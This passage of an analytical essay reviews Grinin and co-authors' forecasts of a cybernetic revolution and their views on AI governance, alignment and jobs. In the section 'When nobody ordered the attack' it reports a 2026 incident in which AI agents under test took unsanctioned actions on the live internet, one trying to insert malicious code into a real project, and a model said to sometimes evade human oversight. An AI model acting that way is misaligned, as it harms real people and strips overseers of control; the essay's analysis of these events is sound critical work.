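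Goldstone accepts the two trends and asks who will benefit from them. If only the rich can afford much longer lives, he doubts that democracy will survive. He also asks whether people would put up with so much regulation, and whether robots should care for the old or free human workers to do it. The book's predictions about technology could be right without answering these questions. Harper mostly summarises the book, though he finds it "both intriguing and frightening" that self-regulating systems might make decisions beyond human control.

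### Could events prove it wrong?

The predicted start of the final phase is hard to test because the Grinins have given several dates for it. Grinin's 2016 essay gives both "between the 2020s and 2030s" and "between the 2030s and 2040s". The Grinins also write that people may underestimate the decisive innovation for some time, and that the nature of a production revolution becomes clear only in its final phase. A defender of the theory could use these points to explain away a missing breakthrough until about 2050.

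The claim that medicine will lead is easier to test, because it would be false if another field transformed production first and medicine only adopted the results. In 2026 it is too early to judge, but developments outside medicine already seem to weaken it. In their 2015 article, Grinin and Grinin expected machines to take over most programming in about the 2050s, well after the medical breakthrough, but AI models already write most of the code at the leading AI companies. The state of neural networks, which counted against robotics in 2015, has also changed greatly.

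An AI boom before about 2030 fits the theory, because information technology is meant to lead until then. This explanation will no longer work if AI is still the main source of change in the mid-2030s.

The evidence for medicine is weaker. Komlosy argues that the COVID-19 pandemic boosted the MANBRIC fields through tests, vaccines and remote services. It did, although she is wrong to describe the pandemic as a crisis that governments and the media constructed, since the disease killed millions of people. But the boost came from an emergency, and the theory requires steady demand over decades. The 2024 book also compares patents since 1985. According to Harper's summary, patents in the MANBRIC fields keep rising, while those in formerly prominent technologies have mostly fallen. But the comparison combines all seven fields, including information technology and robotics, so it can't show that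 medicine is ahead of the others.

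## What Grinin and his co-authors say about artificial intelligence

In the theory, information technology leads only until the 2030s, so AI belongs to a phase that is about to end. Grinin, Grinin and Grinin (2024) set out their view of AI in two articles, *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence*, published in March and September of that year. The third author, Igor L. Grinin, works at Volgograd State Technical University.

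### An engine for self-regulating systems

Grinin and his co-authors define AI as "a specific universal technology" that forms part of almost every self-regulating system, much as an engine forms part of a car or tractor. They expect that engineers will be able to fit an AI block into a system the way they now add memory to a computer. But an engine doesn't determine how every machine works, and some self-regulating systems are medical or genetic and run on other principles. So they can predict a world full of self-regulating systems without giving AI the leading role.

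The comparison suits a face-recognition gate at an airport. It fits less well with the abilities the same article lists for AI, such as having goals, planning actions and coping with unclear instructions, none of which an engine does. The authors also accept that AI already makes final decisions in financial trading, lending and border checks, where there is too much data for a person to handle in time. They hope it will mostly help people decide.

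Grinin and his co-authors prefer to define general AI as AI that could perform most of the tasks a human can. They add motor skills, such as taking keys out of a pocket, so general AI would need a body as well as a program.

### The E-state

Before ChatGPT, Anton Grinin and his usual co-authors wrote about AI mainly as a tool of government. *COVID-19 Pandemic as a Trigger for the Acceleration of the Cybernetic Revolution* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev 2021), published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, connected AI with the pandemic. A revised version appeared in the almanac *Kondratieff Waves* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev 2022).

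The paper introduces "socio-technical self-regulating systems", which check, rate or police people with little or no involvement by officials. Examples are automatic traffic fines, location tracking, China's Social Credit System and the electronic passes used during the lockdowns. Once such systems replace enough inspectors and local officials, the state becomes an "E-state", which has far fewer supervisory bodies and relies mainly on technology. E-government, by contrast, only puts existing services online.

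An E-state would be cheaper to run and could respond faster to its citizens. It would also be more powerful and less flexible, because so much would depend on software and the people who write it. The authors fear that social ratings could become ranks or even castes, and they compare future citizens with nineteenth-century workers who had to adapt to machines. HSE University's *COVID-19 Pandemic Brought Humanity Closer to the Next Stage of Technological Revolution* describes the danger that AI poses to society and human rights as already "systemic". The authors want new privacy laws and expect years of protest before the systems and the public adjust to each other.

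Much of this is plausible, but an emergency is weak evidence for a lasting trend. Most governments dropped their passes when the restrictions ended, and China switched off its national travel-tracking app in December 2022, but face recognition and automatic fines have stayed. Grinin and colleagues also make a serious mistake in the revised paper when they write that the authorities "essentially removed" the procedures for testing vaccines. Pfizer and Moderna tested their mRNA vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers in randomised trials before regulators authorised them.

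### Control the customers

Governments are the main example of what the 2024 articles call the "customers" of AI. The word is misleading in English, because the authors don't mean people who subscribe to a chatbot. They mean those who commission and fund AI, above all states, intelligence services and large corporations. In the September article, Grinin, Grinin and Grinin (2024), in *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence*, argue roughly as follows:

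1. Whoever owns or manages a technology controls it.
2. No non-human intelligence is an independent actor, and none ever will be.
3. The danger therefore comes from elites who escape public control, and society should control them, not the technology.

The authors write that "any technology is controlled by those who control it", which is a tautology. Elsewhere they make the more informative claim that a technology's managers control it, "at least in its primary intended use". That qualification leaves a large exception, because they also say that nobody calculates a technology's other effects.

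Grinin and his co-authors argue that AI will remain a tool, however clever it gets, because machines have always been tools. They dismiss the fears of the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who thinks AI may soon eclipse humanity, as "technological hysteria", but they don't explain why machines that plan should also remain tools. Their argument also fits badly with their own theory, which predicts systems that make complex decisions mostly without people. They could reasonably answer that choosing how to reach a goal is different from choosing the goal, but they never make this distinction.

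Soon after telling readers to control the customers and not the technology, Grinin and his co-authors recommend limits on what AI can do, because nobody can foresee the distant consequences and rules are easier to loosen later than to tighten. Taken literally, the two demands conflict, and the case for limits is the better one. A weaker model gives its owner less power, which partly reconciles them. But they want the limits because they don't know what AI will lead to, whoever owns it, and this worry makes most sense if owners can't fully control it.

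Somebody would have to enforce the limits, and governments are among the customers. Grinin and his co-authors mention a planned Chinese law that would ban training models on data with more than 5 per cent "illegal and harmful" content, and they regard the law as political censorship. They ask how a country could restrict generative AI without making its government stronger, but leave the question open.

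### Globalists, spies and share prices

The authors blame the rush to build AI on intelligence services, companies that want higher share prices, and "globalists", whom they describe as a group of very powerful people who hope to bring society under total control. They name no members of this group and cite no document that shows such a plan. Their closest evidence is an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari on handing decisions over to algorithms. They call it a defence of the idea, though it reads more like a warning.

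As an example of the intelligence services' involvement, they cite IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, which put $100 million into a project to map a cubic millimetre of brain and improve machine learning. They list a $100 million "Apollo Project of the Brain" as a separate project, but the two appear to be the same, because the *Scientific American* article they cite used that nickname for IARPA's programme. The funding shows that the intelligence services are interested in AI, but not that they direct its development.

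The evidence for hype is better. On 12 September 2023 Tesla's shares rose by more than 10 per cent, adding $80 billion to the company's value, after Morgan Stanley analysts linked Tesla to AI. Investors were clearly rewarding talk about AI. This doesn't show that Grinin and his co-authors are right to suggest that the public debate of 2023 was created to lift share prices, and a forecast that benefits a company can still be correct.

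They also state that they "widely used" information from Sergey Karelov's Telegram channel, "The world is not easy". The channel may be reliable, but they acknowledge it in one general note, so readers can't tell how many of the claims come from it. They took Hofstadter's remarks from a Reddit page.

### Alignment as parenting

The September article discusses alignment only briefly. Grinin and colleagues describe it as strengthening a model's desired behaviour and weakening its undesired behaviour so that it benefits people, and they compare this with raising children. This is fair as a rough picture of training by reward. But the comparison is odd for authors who think AI will always be a tool, because parents raise children knowing that they will one day act on their own.

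Grinin and his co-authors accept that alignment has fundamental limits, citing a 2023 paper by Wolf and colleagues, which argued that if a model has any tendency to behave badly, a suitable prompt can bring it out. Grinin and his co-authors respond that ordinary machines fail too, and that safety rules keep the disasters rare and mostly tolerable. This comparison is less reassuring for a system that a user can prompt into misbehaving, since ordinary machine parts such as brakes can't be made to fail that way.

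They propose that developers make their algorithms transparent and stop treating everything people have written, drawn or said as free training material. They also propose that governments break up the monopolies. These measures would limit the owners' power, but publishing a model's code and its billions of parameters wouldn't explain why it behaves as it does. Breaking up monopolies could also add competitors to a race the authors already consider too fast.

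Grinin and his co-authors want all research on mind-reading to stop. Their main example is a decoder that turns brain scans into text. A volunteer first spends up to 15 hours in a scanner listening to podcasts, and the decoder then produces the rough meaning of what the person hears or thinks. This is a threat to privacy in the long run, but a method that needs so much cooperation is far from ready for secret use. Their other example, "thought cloning", has little to do with mind-reading, because it trains software agents to imitate the reasoning that accompanies human actions.

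In the March article, Grinin and colleagues judge existing rules mainly by whether anyone will obey them. They find UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI useful but call it "a mere declaration that no one intends to follow". They consider the White House's AI Bill of Rights far too weak, partly because they believe US agencies themselves break its principles. They welcome the European Union's AI Act as an important step and hope other countries will copy it. Their support fits their main argument, since the Act legally binds the companies that make and use AI.

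### When nobody ordered the attack

Events in 2026 tested the claim that AI is never an independent actor. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was measuring how well AI agents can hack. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. On 28 July, staff noticed unusual data leaving AISI's systems.

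AISI counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts, according to a passage from the technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Some targeted real people and organisations, but none succeeded and AISI knows of no harm. In the most serious case, Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

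In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI later examined why the model pursued this attack. AISI had been uncertain in its technical report how far Mythos 5 recognised that the people were real. If the model thought they were part of the exercise, the attack was more a mistake than an act of defiance, but either way nobody had ordered it.

In the second case, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, the company conceded at the launch that the model still sometimes tries to evade human oversight, and said that making models easier to monitor remains a research priority.

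The Grinins can fairly reply that people created the conditions for the attack. According to AISI, as reported by Cyber Daily, a configuration error left the test tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The staff also hadn't realised that they needed to forbid the models to manipulate people. Developers can also reduce such behaviour. Anthropic found no single root cause in its training of Mythos 5, but it says that the biased reasoning behind the incident has declined across its models over time. OpenAI tested whether models facing a hard or impossible task go beyond their authorised target, and measured a rate of 48 per cent for an earlier model without its usual safeguards and 0 per cent for Astra.

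This reply supports only a weak version of the claim. Neither model is independent in the sense of having its own money, legal rights or freedom from its makers. But AISI's staff didn't want the attack, and OpenAI doesn't want a model that evades oversight. In both cases a model did something the people in charge of it had not chosen, and no hidden elite was needed for that to happen. Astra also shows that fixing one fault doesn't rule out another. Laws still have to bind the companies, because a court can't fine a model, but making owners accountable isn't enough if they can't reliably control what they own. The authors' separate demand for limits on capabilities looks stronger after 2026.

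### When the owners are the problem

There is also good evidence that people misuse AI, as the authors feared. They warned in 2024 that language models would become a propaganda machine and help influence voters. In January of that year, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the calls, and the Federal Communications Commission later fined him $6 million.

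A person, not a model, decided to make these calls, so they support the demand to control the customers. They fit less well with the authors' account of who those customers are, because Kramer was one consultant, not a state, a large corporation or a globalist. A rule that bound only the powerful would not have applied to him. The calls also had no visible effect on the result, since Biden won the primary easily.

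### The forecasts in late 2026

In March 2024 the authors wrote that general AI was "still far away", though they thought it had come much closer than specialists expected. Two and a half years later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared that the era of general AI had begun, according to The Next Web. He was launching a product, and the authors distrust such announcements. But the same report says that GPT-6 Astra matched humans on ARC-AGI-3, a test that OpenAI doesn't run. "Far away" now looks wrong for intellectual tasks. The authors' definition also includes physical tasks, however, and a robot that can do most of those may still be far away.

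They also doubted that many people would pay for chatbots, yet ChatGPT had tens of millions of paying subscribers by 2025. In the same article they say that the digital industry has no breakthroughs comparable to earlier ones, and that this fits their view of the years before the 2030s as a time of improvement and spread. The theory may have misled them here, because expecting the next great breakthrough to come from medicine gave them a reason to see ChatGPT as one more step in information technology.

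Grinin and his co-authors expected AI to reduce demand for programmers and lower most programmers' pay, but only over decades. Programming has changed much faster, since AI models already write most of the code at the leading AI companies. That doesn't show how many programmers other firms will need or what they will pay them, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

The authors' predictions about jobs in general have held up better. They rejected predictions that AI would replace 30 to 50 per cent of jobs by 2030, and there is no sign of replacement on that scale. They also doubted a 2023 IBM forecast that AI would require 40 per cent of the world's workers, or 1.4 billion people, to learn new skills within three years. Those three years have passed with no sign of retraining on that scale. However, the authors may have been too cautious about drivers. They put the threat from robots to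 taxi drivers up to 30 years away, although the American company Waymo was already selling driverless taxi rides in Phoenix and San Francisco when they wrote.

The authors called a tenfold increase in the pace of AI development a significant exaggeration and expected a smaller increase. Measurements up to early 2025 support them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the length of tasks by the time a skilled person needs to complete them. It found that the length of the tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The researchers saw signs of a faster pace in 2024, but nothing close to a tenfold increase. Even at a steady pace, doubling every seven months makes the tasks ten times as long in about two years, so the authors could be right about the pace and still underestimate the results.

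In 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate. Grinin and his co-authors suspected that the announcement served mainly to keep share prices rising. Their doubts were partly right, since Microsoft didn't build it in that form. But OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced a Stargate project of up to $500 billion in January 2025, and its first site, in Abilene, Texas, was running by that September.
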